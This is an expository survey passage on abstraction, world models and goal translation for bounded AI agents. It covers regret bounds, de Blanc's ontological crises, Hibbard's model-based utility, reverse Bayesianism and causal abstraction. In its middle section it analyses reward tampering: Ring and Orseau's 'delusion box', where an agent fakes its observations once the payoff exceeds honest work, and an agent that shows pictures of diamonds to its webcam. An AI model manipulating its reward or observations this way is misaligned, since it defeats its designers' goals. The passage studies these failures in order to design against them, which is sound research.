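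expected regret ≤ √(Γ K R₁(D)) + 2KH√D,

where R₁(D) is the rate-distortion function for the agent's initial beliefs, measured in nats. Γ is an upper limit on the squared expected regret in an episode divided by the information the agent gains from it. The first term is the cost of learning the simplified model, and grows more slowly than the number of episodes. The second is the cost of having simplified, which the agent goes on paying in every episode.

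That bound suits a designer who can say how much loss she will tolerate. More often she knows how much the agent can hold. For an agent that can acquire and retain only R nats, the bound becomes

expected regret ≤ √(Γ K R) + 2KH√D₁(R),

where D₁(R) is the smallest average distortion that R nats allow.

An invented example shows when simplifying helps. Suppose an episode has 10 steps, Γ is 100, and identifying the environment exactly would take a million nats, while 100 nats are enough for a distortion of 0.0001. Over 10,000 episodes the agent can't lose more than 100,000 in total, so the bound for learning the exact environment, which is a million, guarantees nothing. The bound for the simplified model is 12,000, made up of 10,000 for learning and 2,000 for the distortion. Learning the exact environment gives the better guarantee only after about 2.5 billion episodes, because the loss from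 simplifying keeps accumulating and by then outweighs the extra loss from learning the rest.

Both bounds require the set of policies to include all deterministic ones and the set of functions to include those policies' values, so a designer can't reduce the bounds by considering only a few policies. Arumugam and Van Roy also assume that a finite Γ exists and leave the proof to future work. Based on a comparison with earlier results, they suggest that Γ should be around H² when the number of states is finite.

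They get a better guarantee for such finite problems by measuring distortion only in Q* values, the same values that φ_Q* uses to group states. With no tolerated error, the earlier bound grows in proportion to the number of states, while the new one grows in proportion to the square root of that number.

Another version lets the agent choose a grouping of states along with its simplified model. If the model has Z blocks, the information it needs grows roughly as Z² times the number of actions, however many states the environment has. This version would suit a small agent in a vast environment well, but its regret bound is still a conjecture.

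A bounded agent may be unable to do the bookkeeping VSRL requires. In step 2 the agent has to represent a complete environment, at least briefly, even though it compresses because it might not have room for one. Step 1 is more demanding still, because ten unknown yes-or-no facts give 1,024 possible environments. If the simplified models come from the same list, the agent has to compute about a million probabilities in every episode, and with thirty facts the number is about 10¹⁸. The capacity R covers only what the agent learns about its environment, so it leaves out both demands.

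In a shorter paper, *Between Rate-Distortion Theory & Value Equivalence in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Arumugam and Van Roy (2022) describe the standard algorithm for step 1 as feasible when the possible outputs are discrete. The continuous case remains an open problem. The longer paper lists two more obstacles to practical use: representing the agent's uncertainty and finding the best policy in step 4. So the bounds describe how well a bounded agent could do if it didn't have to compute the compression itself.

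### Agents that can reach many goals

So far every planning agent has had a model, and the only question was how detailed to make it. In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that an agent could do without one, because the world is its own best model. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that this can't work for an agent that is good at many goals with several steps. They make three assumptions:

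- **The environment** is an MDP without rewards. It has a finite number of states, which the agent observes fully, and at least two actions. Its probabilities never change, and the agent can get from any state to any other.
- **The goals** are sequences of up to n subgoals, such as reaching cell 5 at some point and then cell 6 on the next step. A goal can also offer a choice between several sequences.
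- **The agent** follows a fixed rule that selects an action from the goal and the history so far. For every goal, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

Under these assumptions, an observer who sees only which actions the agent chooses for different goals can estimate the probability P of any transition with an error of at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

The observer does this by setting goals that amount to bets. Suppose "go" from cell 1 succeeds with probability 0.8. The agent takes one of two starting actions, A or B, and then tries "go" from cell 1 ten times. It meets the goal if it started with A and gets at most k successes, or started with B and gets more than k. Its starting action therefore shows which outcome it is betting on. When k is 7, a perfect agent bets on more than 7 successes, which has a probability of 0.68. When k is 8, it bets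 on 8 or fewer, which has a probability of 0.62. Because the agent switches its bet when k reaches 8, the observer estimates the probability of success as 8 out of 10, or 0.8.

More trials give better estimates, but they require an agent that can handle longer goals, since m trials take 2m + 1 subgoals. With 100 trials, the error is at most 0.042 if the agent achieves at least 90% of the best possible success rate, and at most 0.057 if it achieves only half. Even a mediocre agent must therefore have an accurate model if it can pursue long goals. The proof requires competence only at a small set of these bets.

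Under the theorem, the agent can still ignore rare events. If a transition has a probability of 0.001, the same 90% agent with 100 trials could be wrong about that probability by 0.0033, more than three times its value. An agent that cares only about the next step needs no model. Richens and colleagues prove this with an environment where every action has the same effects. Any choice is optimal there, so the probabilities can't be inferred from the agent's choices.

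They tested a simpler version of the extraction method in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on records of random behaviour, with ten agents for each record length, and compared the extracted probabilities with the true ones. The table shows the average error.

| Steps of training data | Goals of depth up to 10 | Up to 50 | Up to 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.157 | 0.155 |
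| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.077 | 0.073 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.031 |

The agents broke one of the theorem's assumptions, because at every level of training they failed completely at some goals. The method still worked, which suggests that good average performance may be enough. The experiment shows that an observer can recover a model from behaviour alone. It doesn't test the more surprising claim that agents built without a model acquire one anyway, because these agents were planners with an explicit model.

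The theorem is less help in choosing an abstraction, because it takes the state space as given. The observer writes each goal in terms of those states and recovers probabilities for them. If the states are rooms, the theorem shows that the agent can predict moves between rooms, but not whether it can predict moves between cells. The rooms must also form an MDP of their own, which they don't in the building with the sticking door.

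The result resembles the one about value equivalence, where only the true model is right for all policies and functions. An agent that must be able to reach every goal stated in terms of cells needs an accurate model of the cells, except for rare events. If it lacks the capacity for such a model, it must do badly at some of those goals, and the choice of abstraction determines which ones.

A world model also uses the agent's resources even if nobody designed it, because the information has to be somewhere in whatever produces the agent's behaviour. Extracting that information takes further work by the observer. Even the small test environment has 2,000 combinations of state, action and next state, and each needs its own series of bets.

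### When to look more closely

An agent can change its level of detail during an errand. The delivery robot can follow the room map along the corridor and consult the detailed map at a tight corner. In *Principles of Metareasoning* (1991), Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald gave a rule for such decisions. They treated a computation as an action whose value is the expected improvement in the agent's later actions, minus the value lost to the time and effort the computation takes.

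Suppose the room map shows that route A is better than route B by 1 on average. With probability 0.3, a blocked passage makes B better by 4, and otherwise A is better by about 3.1. Checking the detailed map would reveal which case applies, at a cost of 0.5. The robot takes A by default, but if the check shows that the passage is blocked, it switches to B and gains 4. The net value of the check is therefore 0.3 × 4 − 0.5 = 0.7.

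The check is valuable only because it can change the robot's decision. If A were better in both cases, even a perfect map would have no value. If the check is right only four times in five, the robot will sometimes switch to B by mistake, and the gain falls to 0.8 × 0.3 × 4 − 0.2 × 0.7 × 3.14 = 0.52, barely more than the check uses up.

Psychologists have used related ideas to predict which details people attend to when they plan. But to apply the rule, the robot needs to know the 0.3 and the 4 before it makes the check, and estimating them also takes computation. It could first work out whether the estimate is worth computing, but that would take computation too, and the same question would arise again without end.

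Russell and Wefald stopped the regress with approximations. Their programs estimated the value of one more step of computation as if the agent would have to act immediately afterwards. This estimate takes little computation, but it can miss steps that are useful only together. If B is better only when two switches are in the same position, and each is equally likely to be up or down, looking at one of them never changes the decision. A robot that values each look separately will look at neither, even when the benefit of looking at both would far outweigh the effort.

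The other remedy is to learn in advance when the detailed check is worthwhile. If this learning takes 1,000 units of effort and the check then gains 0.7 units each time, the total gain exceeds the effort after 1,429 decisions of the same kind. The learning is worthwhile for a robot that will spend years in one building, but a robot that moves to a new building every week may never make enough of these decisions.

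## Translating a goal when the model changes, 2011 to 2021

A robot that uses a detailed map only to choose a route can keep its goal on the room map. A problem arises when a new model replaces the old one, as the laser scan replaced the room map. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) looked for a way to translate a utility function from the old model to the new one. He imagined an agent that has learned classical physics and must keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which it calculates from the movement of atoms. If the agent switches to quantum mechanics, its new model may not contain atoms, and then the old utility function can't be applied.

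De Blanc wants programmers to write a utility function by hand for one model that they understand. Before anyone switches the agent on, a program would translate this function to every other model the agent might adopt. He works out the translation from an old model, O₀, to a new one, O₁.

### A map from the new model to the old

Both are finite-state models, which resemble MDPs without rewards, except that the agent doesn't see the states directly. Each state determines the probability of each observation, and a matrix A contains these probabilities. For each action x, a matrix Tˣ contains the probabilities of transitions between states. The actions and possible observations are the same in both models because they depend on the agent's body.

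The translation uses a map φ from the new states to the old ones. φ can be uncertain, in which case it gives each new state a probability distribution over old states. The utility of a new state s is then

U₁(s) = Σ φ(t|s) U₀(t), summed over the old states t.

φ maps each new state to probabilities over the old states, and the new state's utility is the average of the old states' utilities, weighted by those probabilities. Mathematicians call this pulling U₀ back through φ. Every new state gets a utility because φ is defined on all of them.

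De Blanc sets three requirements for φ:

- It depends only on the structure of the two models, so the names of the states don't matter.
- If the models are identical apart from those names, φ matches each state with its counterpart.
- If the models are nearly identical, φ nearly does so.

To find such a map, he also looks for a second one, ψ, from the old states to the new. The old model can then stand in for the new one: translate a new state with φ, apply an action in the old model, and translate the result back with ψ. In a perfect match, this would give the new model's own prediction, and the same would hold with the models swapped. This is the idea of bisimulation, but de Blanc measures failures instead of forbidding them. He chooses φ and ψ to minimise

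Σ D(T₁ˣ‖ψT₀ˣφ) + D(A₁‖A₀φ) + Σ D(T₀ˣ‖φT₁ˣψ) + D(A₀‖A₁ψ),

where the sums run over actions and D adds up the Kullback-Leibler divergences for all the starting states. (The printed formula has an extra map in each observation term, which makes the matrix sizes incompatible. This version follows de Blanc's description in words.)

### Four locations that turn out to be five

De Blanc's agent believes it is in a corridor with four locations. It can step left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then discovers that the corridor has five locations. The table shows the best φ that his program found and the utilities that φ gives for two goals, of which De Blanc considers only the first.

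| New location | Matching old location | Goal: right end | Goal: third location |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 (probability 0.503) or 3 (0.496) | 0 | 0.496 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The goal "Stand at the right end" translates exactly. The agent can see the right end, so the observation terms match the right end in one model to the right end in the other. The middle locations all look alike, so φ can match them only by where they lead, and that has changed.

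In the old corridor, location 3 was two steps from the left end and one step from the right end. In the new corridor, location 3 is two steps from the left end, but location 4 is one step from the right end. The translated goal favours location 4 but gives about half credit for location 3. An agent that starts at the left end will therefore walk past location 3 to location 4, unless the penalty for the extra step is more than 0.504.

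The half credit results from using the Kullback-Leibler divergence. Suppose φ matched new location 3 entirely with old location 3, and both maps matched the ends with each other. The old model would then predict that a step right leads to the right end. The step actually leads to location 4, which would have a predicted probability of zero, so the divergence would be infinite. Matching location 3 entirely with old location 2 would also make the divergence infinite, this time for a step left. Splitting the match keeps the divergence finite, but the prediction is still poor because it gives location 4 a probability of only 0.36.

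The agent uses 0.496, originally a probability in an imperfect match between two descriptions, as a strength of preference. It is now indifferent between standing at location 3 for certain and having a 49.6% chance of standing at location 4. Whoever gave the original order expressed no such preference. If the agent had recorded that the order was ambiguous, it could have asked which location was meant.

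De Blanc observes that translating a state to the other model and back nearly recovers it. This is true of the ends and roughly true of the old model's middle locations, which are recovered correctly about 85% of the time. But location 3 in the new model is recovered correctly only 28% of the time.

De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and says it is intractable for large models. For example, a floor of 20 by 50 metres has 100,000 ten-centimetre cells, so each action would need a matrix with ten billion entries. His program used hill-climbing, which starts from random maps and makes small changes until none helps. It found several local optima, and the published map is the best of ten runs, so a better one may exist. He also leaves open what to do when the agent's sensors change, or when the two models are continuous or use different time steps. In the forum discussion *Ontological Crises in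 Artificial Agents' Value Systems by Peter de Blanc*, readers asked why he chose the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which isn't symmetric, and doubted that anyone could write such an algorithm before settling the philosophical questions.

### Goals about observations

An agent can avoid translation if its goal refers only to its observations, since these mean the same thing under any model. AIXI, an idealised agent defined by Marcus Hutter, is such an agent. It considers every computable explanation of its inputs and maximises a reward that is one of those inputs. De Blanc objects that people build agents to change the world, that a reward signal is only a proxy for those changes, and that the agent may try to manipulate the signal.

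Ring and Orseau made this objection more precise with a "delusion box", a device that lets an agent replace its own observations with any it likes. Hibbard (2011) summarises their argument in *Model-based Utility Functions*. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, honest work earns 0.8 per step, and the agent assigns probability P to the box existing. Trying to use the box is worth at least P per step, while honest work is worth at most 0.8P + (1 − P). The agent will therefore choose the box once P exceeds 0.83, and it can raise P by exploring.

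Hibbard's own proposal has two steps. The agent first learns a model of its environment, choosing the one that makes the best trade-off between simplicity and fit to its history h. It then calculates utility from the hidden states z of that model:

u(h) = Σ P(z|h) u(h, z).

In one of Hibbard's examples, the environment contains a switch that keeps its position for four steps and then takes a new one at random. The agent scores 1 whenever it predicts the next position correctly. If it watches the switch, it is right on three steps out of four and half the time on the fourth, averaging 0.875. If it uses the delusion box to fake its observations, it loses track of the switch and averages 0.5, so it has a reason to leave the box alone. Hibbard gives examples, not a general proof, and he notes that this reason disappears in a deterministic environment the agent has already learned, because it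 learns nothing more by watching.

The programmers can't know in advance what the learned model will contain, so they write the goal as a description, such as "John Smith is healthy", and the agent looks for whatever fits it. The agent can repeat the search whenever its model changes. This would handle the corridor better than de Blanc's map does, because the description keeps information that the old list of utilities had lost. "One step from the right end" picks out location 4, and "two steps from the left end" picks out location 3.

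The drawback is that everything now depends on the search, and Hibbard assumes an algorithm for it rather than providing one. In another of his examples, the description is "the environment variable that is not observed", which fails if the model has no such variable or has two. The agent must then give up or keep learning in case it finds a match. The agent also uses only its most probable model, so it would ignore another model with a probability of 49%.

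### Finding diamonds in an unfamiliar model

*Diamond maximizer* (Yudkowsky, 2015) poses the problem of specifying an agent with vast computing power that makes as much diamond as possible. This test problem removes most difficulties other than relating the goal to the agent's model. Diamond seems easy to define, as carbon atoms each bound to four other carbon atoms. *Ontology identification problem*, a page on Arbital, an explanatory website to which Yudkowsky contributed, divides the remaining difficulty into two problems. The programmers may not know what carbon atoms are ultimately made of, or they may know exactly but still be unable to find the diamonds in the agent's model.

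The second problem is severe for AIXI, whose explanations can be any computer programs that predict its inputs. A program might predict a webcam's images perfectly, and may contain an atom-by-atom model of the room, but there is no general rule for reading the number of diamonds out of it. Rewarding the agent for images of diamonds would only encourage it to put pictures of diamonds in front of the webcam.

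Arbital suggests restricting the agent to models written in a language that represents objects and causes explicitly. A program could then search for things bound to four similar things, or for whatever causes pictures of diamonds, and repeat the search whenever the model changes. This search would be safer if some variables were certain to have counterparts in any good model. Later work on natural latents tries to prove that such variables exist. The agent could also ask its programmers about unclear cases, but it would have to be able to find them in its new model.

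A bounded agent would face these problems long before it discovered new physics. It would model an aeroplane in terms of wings and a chemical reaction in terms of atoms, and even finding a more efficient way to represent diamonds could break the link between its model and its goal.

### An agent that never gives up its model

De Blanc's agent switches explicitly from one model to another, but not every agent can do that. If programmers define an agent's prior beliefs and utility function over the same set of states, the agent can never adopt a model outside that set. Its utility function will still apply, but the agent will either become more and more confused by new evidence or explain it in the old terms.

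Arbital's page describes an agent called AIXI-atomic, which considers only universes made of classical atoms. When it sees the results of quantum experiments, its simplest explanation is that a gigantic computer made of atoms is simulating quantum physics and controlling its webcam. Its utility function still has meaning, but the agent now tries to make diamonds in the universe that contains the computer, and it isn't clear what that would lead it to do in ours.

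The same thing can happen on a small scale in the corridor. Suppose every model the agent can consider has four locations, but allows a step from either middle location to fail and leave the agent where it was. The real corridor has five locations, so each crossing takes exactly four steps, one more than the agent would expect without failures. Its best explanation is that steps from the middle locations fail one time in three. This gives a four-step crossing a probability of 8/27, or about 0.30, the highest under any of its models, so the agent will keep this explanation however often it crosses the corridor.

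If the agent's goal is to stand at the third location, its expected utility is the probability it gives to being there. That probability depends on which end it has come from:

| Real location | De Blanc's translation | Old model, coming from the left end | Old model, coming from the right end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.496 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.80 | 1 |

For example, when the agent comes from the left, it is sure that its first step took it to its second location. It believes that its next step worked with probability 2/3, so at the real location 3 it gives itself a 67% chance of success. It can do better by walking to the right end and taking one step back. It is then at location 4 and certain of success.

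This agent has no crisis, and its utility function is well defined throughout. But its preference between locations 3 and 4 now depends on failed steps that never happened. If the person who gave the order meant two steps from the left end, the agent will stand in the wrong place and be certain it is the right one.

A commenter on Arbital's page objects that the problem comes from writing a model and a definition of diamond by hand. An agent that had learned the word "programmer" from experience could use the same learning process to find programmers again under a new theory. This is plausible and close to Hibbard's repeated search, but it works only if the agent's experience distinguishes between the possible readings. Every example from a four-location corridor fits both readings of "third location". The commenter agrees that getting an agent to care about the outside world is difficult,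 a difficulty that later writers call the pointers problem.

### Rescuing a utility function

Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function* proposes a default rule for goals that refer to something the new theory breaks into parts. If X turns out to consist of Y, the agent should value Y as it valued X. Someone who cares about warmth and then learns that heat is the disordered motion of particles should keep preferring warm summers to cold ones, because warmth still exists under the new theory.

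Arbital presents this as a claim about what agents should do, because consistency alone doesn't require it. An agent that stops caring about warmth is as consistent as one that values the motion of particles. But it would be strange to lose interest in one's friends after learning they are made of cells, and the rule is a sensible default for cases like that.

It helps less when the old concept doesn't correspond to one thing. Someone who had counted chilli peppers and fireplaces as "hot" in the same sense would have to decide whether she valued both kinds of heat. A diamond maximiser that learns about neutrons has to decide whether carbon-14 counts as carbon, since it forms the same bonds as the common isotope but has two more neutrons. Knowing all the physics wouldn't settle that. The corridor is another case, because the old third location doesn't correspond to any single new location.

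### Beliefs when new possibilities appear

An agent with a new list of possibilities also has to decide how likely each one is. Ordinary Bayesian updating can rule out possibilities but doesn't cover adding new ones. In the working paper *Reverse Bayesianism* (2010; final version 2013), Karni and Vierø proposed a rule for revising probabilities when possibilities are added, within a theory of choice like Savage's.

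They define a state as an assignment of one consequence to each available act, so two acts and two consequences give four states. If the agent discovers a third consequence, there are nine states, and the five new ones are alternatives to the old ones. Philosophers call this expansion. If the agent discovers a third act instead, the result is a refinement with eight states, because each old state splits into two according to what the new act would lead to.

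In both cases, the rule keeps the ratios between the old probabilities. Suppose the four old states have probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and the five states added by expansion receive 0.2 in total. The old states' probabilities then fall to 0.32, 0.24, 0.16 and 0.08. Under refinement, the probabilities of the two parts of each old state add up to its old probability. Karni and Vierø derive the rule for expansion from the axiom that an agent's preference between two acts stays the same if the acts differ only in the old states. Their theory doesn't determine how much probability the new states should get.

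Utilities carry over because a separate axiom requires the agent to rank lotteries over the old consequences as she did before. The axiom therefore assumes an answer to the question de Blanc asked. It makes sense only if the agent can still recognise the old consequences in her new model.

Steele and Stefánsson (2021), in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, argue that rationality doesn't always require keeping the ratios. In their example, a cinema is showing a French or German film, which may be a thriller or a comedy. Suppose you think German is twice as likely as French, and then realise that the film could be a drama. If you give dramas a probability of 0.4 and believe that nine in ten of them are French, the probability of a German film falls from 0.67 to 0.44, and French becomes more likely. The ratios between the probabilities of the four original combinations of language and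 genre needn't change, so Karni and Vierø's rule still holds for states. It fails for the broader propositions "French" and "German", which now include dramas.

Steele and Stefánsson therefore restrict the rule to pairs of propositions whose relative probability the new possibilities don't affect. Mahtani's *Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes* (2020) gives two examples that also raise problems for this version.

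In the first example, you are staying in a flat with Bob, who is a tenant, and his landlord. You hear someone singing in the shower and give each of them a probability of 0.5 of being the singer. You then realize there may be another tenant. The unrestricted rule keeps "Bob" and "a tenant" equally likely, so the other tenant gets a probability of 0. The restricted rule requires only that Bob and the landlord stay equally likely, so you can give all three people a probability of 1/3.

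In the second, someone is about to toss a fair coin, and you believe the tails side always shows a lion. You then realise some coins show Stonehenge instead. The restricted rule keeps "heads" and "lion" equally likely, so if Stonehenge gets a probability of 0.1, heads must fall to 0.45, even though it should stay at 0.5 because the coin is fair.

The two cases have the same formal structure but need different answers. Mahtani concludes that no plausible restriction will save the rule, and that a theory must account for how the agent was disposed to regard possibilities she hadn't thought of. For example, you would presumably have given tails a probability of 0.5 whatever picture was on it. Her argument also counts against de Blanc's first requirement, that only the structure of the models should matter. If structure doesn't determine what you should believe about a coin, it may not determine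 what "the third location" should mean either.

Later work loosens the rule in several ways. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) allow a discovery to rule out some of the old states. Schipper (2025) shows that an agent with even slight doubts about her prior may seem to break the rule, because becoming aware of something new can make her switch to a different prior. Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, responds to Mahtani by having the agent first revise her set of possibilities and only then extend her beliefs to it.

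The corridor example shows why the first stage matters. An agent that becomes certain there are five locations assigns probability zero to every state of the four-location model. The ratio between any two of these probabilities is then zero divided by zero, so the rule has no defined ratio to preserve until the agent decides which new locations correspond to which old ones.

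## Causal models at two levels, 2017 to 2026

An agent that has matched the terms of two models still needs to know whether an action has the same effects in both. Since 2017, researchers have studied this question with structural causal models. Each variable in such a model has an equation that gives its value in terms of other variables and background conditions. The background conditions are determined outside the model and have a probability distribution. An intervention replaces a variable's equation with a constant and leaves the other equations unchanged.

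LDL and HDL are the two main kinds of blood cholesterol. Suppose that both depend only on background conditions, such as diet, and that an invented index of heart risk equals LDL minus HDL. A simpler model might replace the two with their total, so that "set total cholesterol to 200" is a single intervention, but a doctor could carry it out in many ways. If LDL is 150 and HDL is 50, the risk is 100, but if both are 100, the risk is 0. No equation for the risk in terms of the total can be right in both cases, so the total isn't a proper target for intervention.

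The example comes from a real dispute described in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues, 2017). Experimenters put patients on diets that changed their total cholesterol. Some found that a higher total increased heart disease, and others found that it reduced heart disease. Rubenstein and colleagues attribute the conflict to the use of total cholesterol as a variable, because it combines LDL, which they take to be harmful, with HDL, which they take to be protective. Two diets can therefore raise the total equally and have opposite effects.

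The same mistake can defeat the purpose of a goal. An assistant told to lower a patient's total cholesterol could reduce HDL from 50 to 20 and leave LDL at 150. The total would fall from 200 to 170, but the risk would rise from 100 to 130.

Whether a coarse variable works also depends on which interventions are possible. If every diet the patient could follow kept LDL at three times HDL, the risk index would always be half of total cholesterol, so total cholesterol would be a good target. The difference between LDL and HDL works for any diet, as long as the risk index is the only effect that matters.

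### Two routes to the same answer

Rubenstein and colleagues turned this requirement into a definition. A map τ sends each detailed state to a coarse one, and a map ω sends each allowed detailed intervention to a coarse one. The coarse model is an exact transformation of the detailed model if, for every allowed intervention i,

τ[P_L(i)] = P_H(ω(i)).

P_L(i) is the distribution of detailed states after intervention i, and τ turns it into a distribution of coarse states. P_H(ω(i)) is the distribution of coarse states after the matching coarse intervention. Intervening in the detailed model and then abstracting must therefore give the same result as abstracting first and then intervening in the coarse model.

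Every coarse intervention must also have at least one detailed counterpart, and ω must preserve order. This means that if one intervention extends another, the same must hold for their coarse versions. Suppose an office has two heaters, the first normally on, and the coarse model counts how many are running. Switching off the second heater leaves one running, so ω might translate it as "set the count to 1" and translate switching off both as "set the count to 0". Someone who has switched off the second heater can then switch off the first as well, but in the coarse model she would have to undo "set the count to 1" before setting it to 0. The definition therefore rules out this translation, even though both routes give the right count each time.

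Averages can be good targets under a simple condition. Suppose the first of two radiators adds 3 degrees to room A and 1 degree to room B for each kilowatt, while the second adds 2 degrees to each room. Both add 4 degrees in total, so the average room temperature rises by 4 degrees for each kilowatt of average power, however the radiators share the load. If the second radiator added only 3 degrees in total, the effect would depend on the split. The condition on totals resembles lumpability. (Rubenstein and colleagues print a formula that would give 2 degrees here, because it omits the number of radiators. The version in Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, is correct.)

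### Closing the loopholes

Beckers and Halpern argue that exact transformations are too easy to find. If two models allow no interventions and their background conditions are certain, only one state of each model ever occurs. A map that sends every state of one model to the state that occurs in the other then satisfies the definition, so each model is an exact transformation of the other, even if one describes the weather and the other a card game. *Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024) gives a case in which a transformation remains exact even after the causal link between two coarse variables is gone.

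Both cases depend on convenient probabilities. Beckers and Halpern therefore define a uniform transformation, which must work for every distribution of the detailed background conditions. A transformation is uniform exactly when some map between the two sets of background conditions makes the routes agree case by case.

The designer can still choose ω, and the choice can hide a bad abstraction. In the cholesterol example, she could translate "set LDL to 150 and HDL to 50" as "set the total to 200 and the risk to 100", and do the same for every other combination. The two routes would then always agree, because the coarse intervention sets the risk directly and the coarse model never has to predict it from the total.

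Beckers and Halpern close this loophole by letting τ determine ω. They take all the detailed states in which the chosen variables have their new values, map them to coarse states, and look for the coarse intervention that allows exactly those coarse states. Fixing LDL at 150 and HDL at 50 fixes the total at 200 but doesn't itself fix the risk, so the only correct translation is "set the total to 200". Setting both to 100 has the same translation, so the contradiction reappears.

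Every coarse state must also have a detailed counterpart. Otherwise, a designer could add a coarse variable that equals 1 for every detailed state and let the coarse model behave arbitrarily when the variable is 0. A model that meets these conditions is a τ-abstraction.

A τ-abstraction may still contain variables that an agent can't set independently. In one of Beckers and Halpern's examples, a picture has 100 by 100 pixels, and the coarse model counts the black pixels in the upper half and in the left half. The halves share 2,500 pixels, so the counts can't differ by more than 2,500. Making the whole upper half black therefore forces the left count to be at least 2,500.

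Another example describes a falling object by its kinetic and potential energy instead of its mass, height and velocity. Any combination of energies is possible at any mass above zero, so setting the mass to 4 translates to no intervention on the energies. But changing the mass from 2 to 4 doubles both energies. The abstraction works only if the designer excludes interventions on mass alone.

A strong abstraction rules out both problems. Every coarse intervention must be possible, and the two routes must agree for every detailed intervention that has a translation. Constructive abstraction, the version Beckers and Halpern expect to be most useful, also divides the detailed variables into separate groups, with one coarse variable for each group and possibly some detailed variables left out. In their example, 99 voters form three groups of 33 who respond alike to two advertisements, and the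 coarse model records each group's votes and who wins. This model can predict the effect of running an advertisement, but it can't represent an intervention that changes a single voter's vote, because that doesn't fix the group's total.

### Measuring how far off a model is

Few useful abstractions are exact. In *Approximate Causal Abstractions* (2020), Beckers, Frederick Eberhardt and Halpern allow the two routes to end in different coarse states and measure the distance between them. Later researchers combine these distances in different ways, which can change how accurate a model appears. Suppose 95% of diets that bring the total to 200 leave LDL at 150 and HDL at 50, and the rest leave both at 100. A coarse model that predicts a risk of 100 has an average error of 5, but its worst error is 100, which makes it useless to an agent that switches to the rarer kind of diet.

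Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026), in *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, compared over thirty measures of whether a coarse model is valid. They built ten simulated systems, including a gas, a population of predators and prey, a transistor circuit and the MOS 6502 processor. Each came with a coarse model known to be right and deliberately broken versions of it. Some of the measures compared predictions or information content, while others compared the effects of interventions.

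The Causal Abstraction Error is computed by choosing a random coarse intervention and a detailed intervention that carries it out, running both models, and averaging the differences. The detailed variables that the abstraction leaves out are also disturbed. If this changes the coarse outcome, they should not have been left out.

In six controlled tests, only this measure detected every broken abstraction. Versions that didn't disturb the omitted variables missed two. Interchange intervention accuracy, a popular measure for neural networks, detected only two. It copies part of a network's internal state from one run into another and checks whether the output changes as the coarse model predicts. The six tests favoured causal measures, because each broken model either matched the valid one when no one intervened or failed only under particular interventions. But causal measures also separated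 valid from invalid models best across the ten systems.

For most systems, about 30 interventions were enough to detect a broken model almost every time. Méloux and colleagues show that the number of tests needed to find an error is inversely proportional to how often the error appears. If a model is wrong for one intervention in a hundred, a tester needs about 300 random interventions to have a 95% chance of seeing the error.

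### Levels that run on their own

A coarse level would be especially useful if an agent could follow it over time without ever looking at the details. Fernando Rosas and colleagues (2024), in *Software in the natural world*, compare such levels to software, which a programmer can understand without knowing the voltages inside the computer. They define three conditions:

- **Informational closure:** the coarse history predicts the coarse future as well as the detailed history does.
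- **Causal closure:** grouping coarse histories by what they predict about the coarse future gives the same groups as grouping detailed histories by what they predict about it.
- **Computational closure:** if we group detailed histories by what they predict about the detailed future, we can merge these groups to get the groups for the coarse process.

The first two conditions are equivalent. If the details add nothing to the predictions, detailed histories with the same coarse history predict the same coarse future, so the two groupings agree. Conversely, if the groupings agree, the details can't add anything. Either condition implies the third, because detailed histories that predict the same detailed future also predict the same coarse future.

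The third condition doesn't imply the others. Suppose a machine flips a coin every hour and shows the result on a lamp an hour later. Someone who sees only the lamp sees it on or off at random, and would make the same prediction after any lamp history. All these histories therefore form one group, which we can get by merging every group in the detailed process, so the lamp is computationally closed. But someone who can see the coin knows what the lamp will do next, so the lamp isn't informationally closed.

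A lumpable chain is informationally closed, but closure can also hold when the coarse level predicts the effects of actions poorly. Suppose a trolley rolls along a track at constant speed, and the coarse model records only its position. Past positions reveal its speed and direction, so the finer details don't improve the predictions, and all three conditions hold. If someone then picks up the trolley and puts it down at position 5, where it goes next depends on the push she gives it, which "set the position to 5" doesn't specify. The position therefore fails the test for causal abstraction, even though past positions are enough to predict future ones while nobody interferes.

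### Starting from the top, and from several models

*Abstraction between Structural Causal Models* (2022) reviews the definitions proposed since 2017, several of which use category theory, the mathematics of how processes combine. In *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, Lorenz and Tull (2026) use category theory to bring many of these definitions into one framework. They distinguish two kinds of abstraction by the direction in which questions translate between the two levels.

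An upward abstraction starts with a specific detailed intervention, such as setting LDL to 150 and HDL to 50, and finds its coarse version. A downward abstraction starts with a coarse question, such as what happens if someone sets the difference between LDL and HDL. It then finds a matching detailed question, in this case what happens if someone sets both, but doesn't choose particular values for them. For both kinds of abstraction, the two routes must still give the same result.

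Lorenz and Tull show that many causal abstractions, though usually presented as upward maps from a detailed model to a coarse one, are more fundamentally downward maps. The downward direction suits an agent whose goal is set over a coarse variable, because the agent has to work out which detailed variables to change. Lorenz and Tull also define a stricter kind of abstraction, in which the two models must match in their mechanisms as well as in their answers to questions, with each coarse mechanism corresponding to a combination of detailed ones. They prove under what conditions a constructive abstraction meets this standard, but leave open how often familiar examples do.

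All these definitions relate one detailed model to one coarse model. But an agent may know several parts of its world in detail and have only a rough idea of the rest. *Multi-Level Causal Embeddings* (Schooltink and Zennaro, 2026) lets several detailed models map into different parts of the same coarse one, so a coarse variable no longer needs a counterpart in every detailed model.

Their example is a forest with humans, predators, deer and squirrels. One group of researchers models hunting, deer, squirrels and berry bushes. Another models wolves, eagles, red deer, fallow deer and squirrels. To combine the models, we add wolves and eagles together to get predators, add the two kinds of deer together, and leave out the berry bushes.

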